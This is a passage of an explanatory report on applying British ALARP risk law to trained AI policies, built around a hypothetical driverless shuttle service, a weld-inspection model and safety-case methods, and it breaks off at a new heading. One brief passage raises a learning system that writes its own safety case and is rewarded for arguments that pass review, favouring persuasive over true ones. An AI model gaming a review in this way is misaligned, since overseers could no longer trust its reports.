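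ONR treats reducing uncertainty as part of the same duty and says operators should consider research or better data, "subject to reasonable practicability". The value of a trial depends on whether its result could change a decision, and value-of-information analysis can express that value in money. For the hypothetical shuttle service, measure C costs so much more than it is worth that a slightly better estimate of its effect would not change the decision. Measure B is close to the threshold for adoption, so a modest trial could settle whether the operator has to adopt it.

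More testing is not always safer. Extending the test of a policy with a true rate of 0.009 from 10,000 trips to 100,000 would cause about 810 more harmful stops if the trips carried passengers. A simulator or test track avoids this harm, but its results are useful only to the extent that it resembles the streets. The operator also has to consider who bears the risk in the meantime. Measure A's benefits already exceed its cost, and it would prevent 0.4 deaths a year, so waiting six months for a more precise estimate would result in 0.2 additional expected deaths.

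## Which safety measures are reasonably practicable for a trained policy?

An operator can test a policy further, retrain it, add equipment or people to catch its mistakes, or use it in fewer places. HSE expects the operator to list such measures and adopt each one unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A safer policy often does its job less well, and it can be hard to decide whether to count that as a cost.

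### The measures and their costs

| Measure | Example for the hypothetical shuttle service | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with a heavier penalty on harm | Shuttles pass cyclists more slowly | Computing, engineers' time, slower trips |
| Collect more data on rare cases | Staged night-time encounters with wheelchair users | Data collection and labelling, then retraining |
| Add a runtime monitor | A separate program brakes when a collision looks likely | Extra hardware, needless stops |
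| Narrow the operating domain | No service on icy roads | Lost fares |
| Add human review | Remote staff approve unusual manoeuvres | Wages, waiting time |
| Test further | Another 10,000 supervised trips | Staff, track time, possible harm during the test |
| Delay release | The present policy stays in use for three more months | Lost or postponed income |

These measures act at different levels of the system, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, distinguishes three in its guidance on autonomous systems (SCSC, 2022). Retraining and better data prevent faults in the policy's calculations. A monitor lets the rest of the vehicle tolerate those faults, and a narrower domain changes what the whole vehicle has to do. One of the club's objectives is that a system should tolerate inputs unlike those it was trained on. For example, a shuttle trained only in dry weather should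 slow down or stop in snow.

Even if two measures reduce risk equally, British practice prefers the one that acts earlier. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) ranks removing a hazard first, then preventing accidents, detecting and controlling them, limiting the harm, and finally evacuating people. By that ranking, a route that avoids a school is better than a retrained policy, which is better than a monitor. Ranking retraining above monitoring is doubtful for neural networks, because engineers can often check a simple braking monitor more thoroughly than a retrained policy, and Oil & Gas UK also gives weight to how certain each measure's effect is.

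Testing alone does not make a policy safer. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement point out in *Interpreting ALARP* that greater confidence in a risk estimate does not change the risk. Retraining can lower the risk but takes time, so the operator should also look for a quicker remedy. If retraining a self-driving car's policy takes three months, the operator could lower the car's maximum speed near schools the same day.

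### What counts as a sacrifice

Lost output counts as a sacrifice, and ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025) also allows lost profit to be counted. The operator of the hypothetical shuttle service could therefore count the fares it lost by driving more slowly. It could not count its passengers' lost time, because HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* excludes costs to anyone other than the duty-holder.

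Delayed income doesn't count in full as a cost either. HSE gives the example of oil that stays in the field while engineers work on a platform. Suppose the town's contract guarantees the hypothetical shuttle service five years of operation from its launch date. A three-month delay would postpone the fares without reducing them, so the operator could count only the interest and any extra running costs.

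The operator must also count every benefit. In HSE's worked example of an explosion at a chemical plant, preventing non-fatal injuries accounts for 28% of the benefit of eliminating the risk. The cost signal for the hypothetical shuttle service includes only deaths, so a comparison based on it would undervalue any measure that also prevents injuries.

Counting the safety benefits of the system itself is more controversial. Suppose slower shuttles would prevent 0.1 deaths a year but lead some passengers to drive instead, which would cause 0.15 deaths a year. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) count a model's benefits against its harms when defining the risk of using it, and compare that risk with the risk of existing practice. Under that definition, the extra deaths in cars would count against the slower policy.

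HSE and ONR take a narrower view of what the duty-holder may count. HSE subtracts risks that a measure transfers to other people from the measure's safety benefit, but its withdrawn guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations limited this to risks that the duty-holder controls, and the operator does not control private cars. ONR also excludes risks outside the duty-holder's undertaking from the ALARP comparison, although ONR itself may consider them when deciding what to permit or enforce.

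A good reason to leave such estimates to the regulator is that an operator gains from a high estimate of the lives its service saves, and nobody can easily check how many passengers would switch to driving. But someone has to make the estimate, because in this example the slower policy causes more deaths than it prevents.

### How much performance does safer training cost?

Experiments from 2026 show that the first reductions in harm can require giving up very little reward. Tomilin and colleagues compared algorithms on a navigation task, using "cost" as the measure of harm. Compared with PPO, which ignored cost, PPOLag with a cost budget of 25 reduced cost by 75% and reward by only 6%. PPOCost, which applies a fixed penalty for harm, reduced cost by 90% and reward by 26%, also relative to PPO. Moving from PPOLag to PPOCost gave up about 16 times as much reward per unit of cost removed as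 moving from PPO to PPOLag.

The choice of algorithm also affects the sacrifice. FOCOPS reached almost the same safety cost as PPOLag and earned slightly more reward than PPO, so the first 75% reduction in safety cost was possible without losing reward. HSE allows a duty-holder to count only the costs necessary for the safety improvement, so an operator that lost 6% of its reward with PPOLag could not claim that loss as a sacrifice if FOCOPS would have worked just as well.

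The same reasoning applies to language models, where training for safety can make ordinary answers less helpful. In *Every Sample Counts*, giving each training example its own constraint reduced this loss of helpfulness from 9% to 5% at the same refusal rate. A developer that could readily use this method could therefore count at most the 5% loss against safety training.

HSE warns that some inputs to a cost-benefit analysis may be wrong by a factor of three or more. It does not find a refusal compelling if the cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, unless the operator has already used the extreme values. With a disproportion factor of 3 and threefold uncertainty, the cost would therefore have to be more than nine times the benefit to justify refusing a measure. The operator could still refuse measure C, which costs 25 times its benefit.

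### Inspecting welds by hand or by model

To compare lost performance with prevented harm, the operator has to express both in money. Di Francesco and colleagues, including researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and HSE, did this for a model for detecting defects in radiographs of welds. They considered cracking, porosity (small gas pockets), and lack of penetration (weld metal missing from part of the joint).

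They compared three ways of inspecting a weld:

- **Manual:** a person examines every radiograph and never makes a mistake.
- **Automated:** a neural network classifies every radiograph, and the operator repairs whatever it reports.
- **Hybrid:** the network classifies every radiograph, and the same perfect inspector checks those it labels as cracking or lack of penetration.

Their analysis used these costs:

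| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Manual evaluation of one radiograph | £350 |
| Repair of cracking | £1,000 |
| Repair of lack of penetration | £3,000 |
| Repair of porosity | £500 |
| Failure from unrepaired lack of penetration | Full failure cost |
| Failure from unrepaired cracking | Half the failure cost |
| Failure from unrepaired porosity | A tenth of the failure cost |

The full cost of a failure is uncertain. About 75% of failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost £240,000 on average, so the overall average is £97,500.

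On 246 test images, the network made 15 mistakes:

| True condition | Images | Labelled correctly | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 77 | 72 | 4 labelled porosity, 1 labelled cracking |
| Cracking | 64 | 62 | 2 labelled sound |
| Porosity | 45 | 37 | 7 labelled sound, 1 labelled lack of penetration |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 60 | None |

The network correctly identified all 60 welds with lack of penetration, but 60 images cannot show that it never misses one. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian estimate, which starts with a prior assumption and updates it with the test results. They assumed no preference among the four labels, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary image for every combination of true condition and label. The average estimate for each label is then:

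(number of images given that label + 1) ÷ (number of images with that true condition + 4)

The network never labelled a weld with lack of penetration "sound" in the test, but the estimated chance that it would do so is 1 in 64. At £97,500 per failure, this adds about £1,520 to the expected cost of automated inspection for each such weld.

The expected costs per radiograph, including repairs and failures, were:

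| True condition | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £92.55 | £43.82 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,155.79 | £3,440.96 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424.17 | £2,282.77 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,501.77 | £4,825.18 |

(The published inputs give lower costs for porosity, about £2,150 automated and £2,030 hybrid, but manual inspection is still the cheapest.)

Manual inspection is cheapest for welds with any kind of defect, and the hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, so the best choice for a project depends on what share of its welds are sound. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. If every defect is a crack, the threshold is 87.2%.

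The hybrid misses as many defects as full automation because nobody checks the welds that the network labels sound. Its human review prevents unnecessary repairs but not failures. An inspector who checked the "sound" labels instead could catch the missed defects but would have to examine about 90% of the sound welds, which would remove most of the saving.

### How much is another test worth?

Di Francesco and colleagues then used value-of-information analysis to decide how much to spend on testing the network. They first found the inspection method with the lowest expected cost given present knowledge. They then imagined a test that revealed the network's exact error rates, chose the cheapest method for each possible result, and averaged the costs. The difference between the two expected costs is the most that any test of the network could be worth.

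For 100 radiographs showing lack of penetration, a perfect test was worth up to £5,107, or about £51 per radiograph. The value was this high because manual and automated inspection had similar expected costs, so the test result could change the choice between them. If the network classified about 270 such welds without an error, automated inspection would become cheaper than manual. For sound welds, further testing was not expected to change the choice, so it had no value.

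A real test is worth less than £5,107 because it leaves some uncertainty. The result also depends heavily on assuming a perfect inspector, which Di Francesco and colleagues call unrealistic but chose as the hardest standard for the network to meet. On their figures, manual inspection would cost more than full automation if the inspector missed more than about 1 in 80 welds with lack of penetration.

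The study stops testing too early for British law. It treats the risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth, while *Edwards* requires the cost to be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In this example, however, a stricter rule would not necessarily require more testing. Manual inspection already catches every lack-of-penetration defect, so testing the network could save money without making the welds safer.

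The break-even rule matters more when choosing between inspection methods. Suppose a project has 1,000 welds, of which 900 are sound and 100 are cracked. The hybrid costs about £384,000, including about £215,000 in expected losses from missed cracks. Manual inspection costs about £450,000, so the study's method selects the hybrid. But manual inspection would avoid those losses for about £282,000 in extra inspection and repairs, only 1.3 times the losses avoided.

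If those losses were entirely harm to people, a disproportion factor of 3 would require manual inspection. The hybrid would become acceptable only when about 95% of welds were sound, instead of 87%. HSE does not apply the factor to avoided damage to the operator's own property, so the threshold would depend on how much of the loss was human harm. The average failure cost of £97,500 is about a twentieth of the £2 million value of preventing a fatality, so the study's figures would not suit welds whose failure was likely to kill someone.

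### One retraining run for many vehicles

A second sensor has to be bought for every vehicle, but one retraining run can improve every copy of a policy. Menon and colleagues make a similar point about software analysis tools, which may cost too much for the risk they remove from one system but be justified if several systems share them.

Measure C costs £1 million a year and prevents 0.02 deaths a year in one town, a benefit worth £40,000. Suppose C were a retraining programme that worked equally well in ten similar towns at no extra cost. It would prevent 0.2 deaths a year, a benefit worth £400,000. The cost would then be 2.5 times the benefit instead of 25 times, so a company running all ten services would have to adopt C under a disproportion factor of 3.

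The calculation is more complicated if ten separate companies run the services. ONR lets neighbouring sites combine shared sacrifices in one ALARP justification only if they belong to the same legal entity. If a supplier charged each company the full £1 million for the retraining, each could refuse it, but at £100,000 each, they would all have to buy it. The supplier's pricing could therefore determine whether the law required a measure that was worthwhile for the ten towns together.

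### Updates and changing good practice

The extra cost of retrofitting a safety measure is a weaker reason to omit it when the measure is software, because an operator can often update old and new vehicles at almost the same cost. That reason still holds when the update needs a sensor or processor that the old vehicles lack.

An operator may also argue that a version isn't worth fixing because it will soon be replaced. Suppose a £200,000 fix to the hypothetical shuttle software would prevent 0.1 deaths a year, but the current version is due to be replaced in three months. In that time the fix would prevent 0.025 deaths, worth £50,000, so it would cost four times its benefit. If the replacement were delayed by nine months, the cost would equal the benefit. ONR accepts such arguments for nuclear facilities only when the end date is irrevocably fixed, and few software release dates are that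 firm.

Good practice can change during a policy's life. Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, new installations should follow current good practice, and existing ones should do so as far as the relevant law requires. A policy retrained from scratch is more like a new installation than an old one, so the operator should compare it with current methods, including any that appeared after the previous release.

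ONR distinguishes good practice from best practice, which may go beyond what the law requires, so an operator need not adopt every promising research result. A method that has worked on a few simulated robots is not yet good practice for a bus, but the operator should still consider it. A method is also not good practice merely because it is common. Many researchers use a cost limit of 25, for example, but that is not evidence that 25 is low enough.

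An operator might want to reuse an earlier ALARP argument for a new town or release. ONR allows something similar for nuclear reactors built repeatedly to one design, provided that overall risks are low and the timescales are reasonable. The operator must still account for differences between locations and lessons from experience. An argument based on shuttles in a flat, dry town would need new work before the same policy drove through a hilly town with frequent ice.

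### When one fix makes something else worse

Safety engineers often argue that a system's total risk is ALARP because each separate risk is ALARP. Menon and colleagues found this argument in a range of industries, usually without a justification. The argument fails when safety measures interact. On a submarine, for example, a measure against fire may increase the risk of drowning.

Interactions are especially likely in a neural network because many behaviours depend on the same internal parameters. Suppose a £300,000 retraining run would prevent 0.1 cyclist deaths a year by making the hypothetical shuttles brake earlier. Counting only those deaths, the run costs 1.5 times its benefit. If the earlier braking also caused 0.06 deaths a year in rear-end collisions, the run would prevent a net 0.04 deaths a year. It would then cost 3.75 times its benefit, and the operator could refuse it under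 a factor of 3.

HSE treats a new kind of hazard created by a safety measure differently. If a braking monitor prevented collisions but threw standing passengers to the floor, the operator would first have to reduce the risk of falls, perhaps with gentler braking or more seats. The operator should reject the monitor only if the remaining risk from falls was greater than the collision risk the monitor was meant to prevent. A test of a new policy should therefore cover all its important behaviours, including those the engineers did not intend to change.

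### Removing a safeguard that now seems too expensive

British regulators resist the argument that an operator may remove an existing safeguard because its cost far exceeds its benefit, even though the same calculation might have justified never installing it. HSE allows duty-holders to relax controls when circumstances change, as long as risks remain ALARP. In its withdrawn guidance for hazardous installations, HSE said that relaxation "will be exceptional". Its examples were new evidence that a substance was far less toxic than previously thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

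The offshore industry calls the rejected argument "reverse ALARP". In Oil & Gas UK's example, an operator declines to repair a broken safety device because the installation will soon close. Oil & Gas UK holds that the device must represent good practice because someone installed it, so the operator cannot use a cost-benefit argument to avoid the repair. An operator may leave the device out if the original reason for it no longer applies, for instance because the hazard is gone.

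Similar questions arise when a new policy is more capable but less safe. Suppose an update would earn the hypothetical shuttle service an extra £3 million a year and raise expected deaths from 1.0 to 1.2. The extra 0.2 expected deaths are valued at £0.4 million. The graded penalty would rise by about £1.3 million, which is less than the extra reward, so training would select the update.

HSE's rules support a different comparison because they measure costs and benefits from the present situation. Keeping the present policy would not reduce the operator's income, so the £3 million is a possible gain rather than an existing sacrifice. The operator should also look for a way to keep the old protection in the new version. Suppose adding the old policy's braking rule to the update as a monitor would hold expected deaths at 1.0 and leave £2.6 million of the gain. The monitor would cost £0.4 million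 and prevent harm worth the same amount, so even a break-even test would require it.

The designer can build this resistance into training with another constraint:

D(π_new) ≤ D(π_present)

Here D is expected deaths a year for the same amount of service. The constraint stops training from trading existing safety for reward, but it should not be absolute. An absolute constraint would forbid partially diverting shuttles from the depot street, because this increases total deaths even though it protects the people at highest risk. If present risk were underestimated by chance, the constraint could also set a limit that no later policy could meet. The operator should be able to make an exception if it records the evidence and someone independent reviews it.

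A strict rule against removal can also discourage operators from trying new safeguards. If the operator of the hypothetical shuttle service voluntarily adopted measure C, it might have to keep C indefinitely, while a competitor that never tried C could lawfully refuse it. Oil & Gas UK's assumption that an installed device represents good practice is weak for software, where developers may add a filter as an experiment. An operator could reduce this problem by agreeing with the regulator in advance on a trial and the results that would justify ending it.

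## Does the duty fall on the organisation or on the agent?

British law places the duty to reduce risk on the operator of the hypothetical shuttle service, which also decides whether to buy a sensor, hire remote staff or stop running on icy roads. The trained policy decides only how the shuttles drive, so it can be the best possible solution to its training problem while the operator is breaking the law.

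### Who owes the duty

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* imposes separate duties on several kinds of person:

- **Employers, towards employees (section 2).** An employer must ensure its employees' health, safety and welfare at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. This covers equipment, training and supervision.
- **Employers, towards everyone else (section 3).** An employer must run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose other people to risk.
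- **Designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers (section 6).** They must make articles for use at work safe, as far as is reasonably practicable, do the necessary testing and tell customers how to use the article safely.
- **Employees (section 7).** They must take reasonable care and co-operate with their employer on safety.

In the hypothetical shuttle service, section 2 protects the mechanics and remote supervisors, while section 3 protects passengers, cyclists and the people who live beside the depot. If the operator buys its driving software, the supplier has duties under section 6. The operator can take over part of those duties by promising in writing to take specified steps, such as keeping the shuttles off icy roads.

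Section 6 fits driverless vehicles imperfectly. It requires an article to be safe when "a person at work" sets, uses, cleans or maintains it, and lawyers could argue about whether anyone at work is using a shuttle that drives itself. Section 3 avoids that argument because it covers the employer's whole undertaking.

### Who has to prove it

In most criminal trials the prosecution must prove every part of its case, but under Section 40 of the Act the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The Times' *Regina v Chargot and Others* (2008) summarises a 2008 House of Lords ruling that reduced the prosecution's burden further. The prosecution need only prove that the state of affairs at work created a risk of injury, without identifying specific breaches. The employer must then prove its defence.

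Parliament heard an objection to this rule within a year of passing the Act. Harold Walker, answering for the Department of Employment, refused to change it because defendants, as part of their duty, would already have considered which precautions were practicable (Hansard, 1975).

A nursing-home company and one of its directors raised the objection again in *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), after a resident died of burns when scalding water entered her bath. They argued before trial that the prosecution should have to prove what was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal and followed *R v Davies*, an earlier case in which a reversing digger had crushed a subcontractor.

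The court in *Davies* reasoned that duty-holders choose to carry on a regulated activity and control it, so the relevant facts are within their knowledge. In complicated cases, the defendant might be the only one with the relevant expertise. This reasoning is especially strong for a trained policy, because the operator holds the driving logs and knows which alternatives its engineers tried.

The court in *Davies* acknowledged that, under this rule, a jury may convict a defendant while doubting whether the defendant could have done more. It accepted this partly because the defendant did not face prison. Individuals now face up to two years in prison, but Lord Hope considered the heavier penalties in *Chargot* and still found the burden proportionate. A director can be guilty alongside the company if the offence results from the director's consent, connivance or neglect.

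### Why a policy cannot be a duty-holder

HSE defines a duty-holder as "the person or organisation that creates the risk". A learned policy is neither, and it has no legal personality or money to pay a fine. The Act treats software as something that people must make safe. A government answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, confirms that section 6 applies to artificial intelligence and machine-learning software.

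Parliament could in principle give software legal personality, as it has done for companies. A duty to do everything reasonably practicable would still be meaningless unless the software also had the money and authority to take safety measures, such as building a barrier, hiring staff or closing the service.

The same distinction appears in the mathematics. Let x stand for everything the operator fixes before training, including sensors, data, staffing, roads and physical barriers. With the graded penalty G from the hybrid design, training solves:

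maximise R(π, x) − G(D(π, x)) over the policies π that are possible with x

Here R is yearly reward and D is expected deaths a year. Training treats x as given. If S(x) is the best score that training can reach with x, and C(x) is the yearly cost of x, the operator's problem is:

maximise S(x) − C(x) over all choices of x, including no service at all

As before, x can include only measures that someone has thought of.

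### The barrier that the policy cannot build

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical shuttle service has diverted some vehicles, which lowers the risk of death for each of the 1,000 people beside the depot to the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.1 expected deaths a year in total. The shuttles pass the depot at 30 km/h, and training can lower that speed. A supplier offers a kerbside barrier for £20,000 a year that would halve the expected deaths at any speed.

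The totals below add lost fares, the graded penalty for the depot residents and, where it applies, the cost of the barrier:

| Speed past the depot | Lost fares a year | Deaths a year, no barrier | Total, no barrier | Deaths a year, with barrier | Total, with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | None | 0.10 | £1.33 million | 0.05 | £0.49 million |
| 20 km/h | £0.40 million | 0.06 | £1.02 million | 0.03 | £0.64 million |
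| 10 km/h | £0.90 million | 0.04 | £1.24 million | 0.02 | £1.04 million |

Without the barrier, training correctly selects 20 km/h. At that speed, the barrier would prevent 0.03 deaths a year, a benefit worth £60,000, and would cost a third of that. Even a break-even test would therefore require the operator to build it. But the offer of a barrier does not change the training problem, so retraining would select 20 km/h again. If a shuttle then killed a resident, proof that the policy was optimal would not show that the operator had done all it could.

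Once the barrier is in place, retraining would raise the speed to 30 km/h, because the extra fares exceed the extra penalty. Expected deaths would rise from 0.03 to 0.05. That is still below the 0.06 expected without the barrier, but HSE resists giving up existing protection for money. The operator should therefore make this decision openly instead of leaving it to a retraining run.

### What the agent has to decide for itself

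Risk belongs in the agent's decisions as well as in the operator's analysis. A shuttle behind a cyclist on a narrow road has to overtake, follow or stop, and no manager can review the choice in time. A yearly ceiling on risk doesn't help either, because one manoeuvre uses a tiny fraction of it. The policy therefore needs some penalty for risk in its objective. In the Munich simulations, weighing risk in every decision helped more than any cap.

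Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, add that excessive constraints may make a system less safe. A car that handed control to a human driver at the first sign of trouble might do so at high speed, when it would be safer for the car to keep control. They also ask, without answering, how a system would know when to consult people and which people to consult.

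A workable division depends on how quickly someone must decide and on whether the decision changes the options, the price or the people at risk. For the hypothetical shuttle service, it might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Speed, distance and braking on an approved road | The policy, at a price of risk that people set |
| Stopping and calling for help | The policy |
| Restarting after a warning | Remote staff |
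| Adding sensors, barriers or new roads | Engineers and managers |
| Setting the ceiling and the price of risk | Senior managers, within the law |
| Releasing, updating or withdrawing the policy | A named senior person |

Route choice is harder to assign to either the operator or the policy. On a single trip it looks like a driving decision, but over 10 million trips it determines which residents bear the risk. The operator could let the policy choose between routes while limiting the risk on each street, and review any change to those limits with the people affected.

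### Where ALARP belongs in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The argument divides that claim into narrower ones until test results or analyses can support each directly. Operators can use a safety case to show an inspector or a court why they thought they had done enough. Three proposals for learned systems differ in how much of the ALARP duty they include.

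Bragg and Habli argued for the top claim through four narrower ones: the system is in a safe configuration, it can change configuration safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state, and that state is itself safe. They left the meaning of "acceptably safe" to the context and didn't mention ALARP, though they recognised that someone must weigh risks against benefits. But an operator could support all four claims without considering the barrier, and they left the supporting evidence for later work.

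They also raised the "highly contentious" possibility that a system might write its own safety case as it learns. Training that rewarded the system for arguments that passed review would favour persuasive arguments, whether or not they were true. A person with no stake in the result would still have to check the arguments.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a fuller set of templates at the consultancy Adelard for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Their definition of "acceptably safe" typically includes a demonstration that risk is tolerable and ALARP. The ALARP claim needs evidence both that the team has identified the potential controls and that it has assessed which are practicable. For a machine-learning component, the controls might include several models that check one another, self-monitoring or more testing. The drawbacks might include a slower response.

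The Adelard templates also list "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. One is that the team may find no practicable way to make the learned component safer by design. The suggested responses include adding a separate safety monitor, limiting the first deployment and not deploying the system at all. ALARP requires the team to consider options like these, which are outside the training problem. The barrier would fit under the claim about potential controls, provided the team analysed hazards on the street as well as inside the vehicle. However, the templates call for a cost-benefit analysis but don't specify how disproportionate a control's cost must be to its benefit to justify refusing it, and Bloomfield and colleagues had not yet applied them to a specific vehicle.

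### What AMLAS-RL adds

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, concentrated on evidence about the policy itself. Their method, AMLAS-RL, adapts an existing method for assuring machine learning and has six stages:

1. **Safety scoping.** The team describes the system and its surroundings and decides which safety requirements the policy must meet.
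2. **Safety requirements.** It translates them into terms that engineers can use in training and testing.
3. **Data management.** A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data, so the team writes plans for training, internal testing and independent verification. The developers do not see the verification plan.
4. **Model learning.** The developers design the reward, then train and test candidate policies.
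5. **Model verification.** A separate team looks for situations in which the chosen policy fails.
6. **Model deployment.** Engineers test the policy inside the complete system and log its errors.

Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. The results were:

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
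|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | No more than 20 on a mission | At most 10% |
| Developers' test, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical model built from 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The trials near the obstacle justified having a separate verification team, because the policy failed to meet two requirements it had appeared to meet. Imrie and colleagues advised returning to the third stage, so they described deployment but did not carry it out. They left tests on a physical robot to future work.

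Even the apparent passes are poorly supported. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is below 58%, so the test doesn't establish the required 60%. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the team compared it with the average of 15.5, and many missions could have exceeded 20 even with that average.

The method also treats its requirements as fixed thresholds. A collision rate of 5.4% passes, and no stage requires the team to check whether a cheap change would reduce it to 3%. Imrie and colleagues suggest adding a program that overrides dangerous actions if faults appear at deployment. Under ALARP, the operator would have to consider that override even if the vehicle had passed every test. But AMLAS-RL relies on a wider safety case to justify the requirements it receives, so a team could use its test results as evidence to support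 the Adelard ALARP claim.

### How review keeps the duty alive

A safety case goes out of date for the same reasons as a cost budget. The Act partly addresses this by requiring most employers to revise their written safety policy as often as appropriate and, under section 6, requiring suppliers to send customers new information when a serious risk becomes known. The continuing duty to the public comes from section 3, which applies for as long as the operator runs its service.

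The operator of the hypothetical shuttle service could hold a review every year and whenever something relevant changes. A software update, a new housing estate or an accident at another company could trigger a review, as could the new data, devices and prices that call for a new budget. Reviewing every measure each month would waste effort and could produce the kind of unused paperwork that ministers criticise in the nuclear industry.

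Good records make the triggers more precise. Suppose the operator had earlier considered the £0.8 million barrier. With the shuttles at 20 km/h, the barrier would have saved only £0.40 million in penalties, so the operator could refuse it. The record should include those figures, the evidence behind them, the name of whoever decided and the price at which the answer would change. The operator would then know to reopen the decision as soon as it received the £20,000 offer. The record would also help the operator meet its burden of proof under section 40.

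A review achieves little unless someone has the authority to lower the budget, restrict speeds or withdraw the policy immediately, without first persuading the managers whose income depends on the number of trips. Raising the budget should require more evidence than lowering it. Withdrawal can also cause harm, for example by stranding passengers at night, so the operator needs to plan for it before the service opens.

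### What the regulators now say about AI

HSE applies the existing Act to AI because the Act sets goals without prescribing technology. An employer must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, then reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. This should include the risk of cyberattack. HSE says it wants AI risk to become an established risk that employers manage like any other.

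Detailed guidance is still to come. HSE's plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI, and research into whether people in major-hazard industries lose skill or attention when they rely on AI for safety decisions. ONR has worked with HSE and the Environment Agency on a regulatory "sandbox", a controlled setting where regulators and companies can explore using AI in nuclear installations.

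The lack of detailed guidance matters because HSE's inspectors normally start from established good practice. In its answer on section 6, the government likewise specifies no tests for AI products and leaves designers and suppliers to develop tests sufficient to demonstrate safety. An operator with no recognised standard to follow must justify more of its decisions from first principles, including its choice of tests.

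## What level of risk do regulators accept from automated vehicles?

Driverless vehicles have more specific rules than most products that contain AI. The European Union has published an indicative death rate for them, and Britain plans to judge them against a careful human driver. An employer that runs these vehicles in Britain also has an ALARP duty to the public under section 3 of the 1974 Act.

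A limit set as an absolute rate stays the same until someone amends it. A limit set by comparison with human drivers tightens only if human driving becomes safer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that human drivers in the United States have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, with no sign of improvement. The ALARP duty to reduce risk tightens whenever a new measure becomes reasonably practicable.

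### The European figure

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles that serve a fixed route or a defined area. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. Within that definition, the manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art.

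A footnote in the EU regulation gives an "indicative" figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The regulation is binding in every member state, but its wording is that manufacturers "could" consider this figure when they bring a system to market. They may use another metric if it demonstrates the absence of unreasonable risk. A system with a higher death rate would therefore not break the law for that reason alone.

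The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking, but left the footnote unchanged. According to the regulation, the EU's scheme for driverless vehicles allows at most 1,500 new registrations of each vehicle type a year, and the EU aims to lift this limit for valet parking first.

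Suppose a manufacturer registers all 1,500 vehicles and each operates for 12 hours a day. The fleet runs for about 6.6 million hours a year, so the figure allows 0.66 deaths a year, or about two every three years. After five years of registering 1,500 vehicles a year, a fleet of 7,500 could cause 3.3 deaths a year at the same rate.

### What an hourly rate leaves open

If each of the hypothetical shuttle service's 10 million yearly trips takes 15 minutes, the fleet operates for 2.5 million hours, and the European figure can be compared with HSE's boundaries:

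| Level of risk | Deaths per 10 million hours | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's ceiling for the public | 40 | 10 |
| Hypothetical shuttle service, present policy | 4 | 1 |
| EU indicative figure | 1 | 0.25 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable boundary | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An engineer who used HSE's ceiling as a safety budget would allow 40 times as many deaths in this town as the European figure would. The gap depends on how many hours the service runs. If those hours doubled, the European figure would allow twice as many deaths, but HSE's ceiling would still allow ten because it limits each resident's yearly risk.

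The European figure is "aggregated", so it doesn't limit anyone's individual risk. If the hypothetical shuttle service cut its deaths to 0.25 a year but half of them were still among the 1,000 people beside the depot, each of those people would face a yearly risk of 1.25 in 10,000. That is above HSE's ceiling, even though the service would meet the European figure.

The figure also does not distinguish one large accident from many small ones. The fleet of 1,500 vehicles would meet it if its only fatal accidents each killed 50 people and happened once every 76 years. HSE's limit for an accident of that size at a major industrial site is once in 5,000 years. Separate budgets for each class of harm, as in the Quantitative Risk Norm, would show the difference.

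The regulation does contain one rule about who is at risk, which is that in an emergency the system must not prioritise protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it. This rule governs how the vehicle chooses between manoeuvres, but not which streets it uses. The regulation leaves member states free to regulate the safety of local transport services, so a national or local authority could add limits for particular streets or groups.

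After approval, the manufacturer must manage the system's safety over its lifetime so that it stays compliant as sensors wear and new traffic situations arise. Taking the state of the art into account may lead a manufacturer to set stricter criteria, but the regulation has no equivalent of ALARP's gross disproportion test for deciding whether the manufacturer must adopt a particular measure.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

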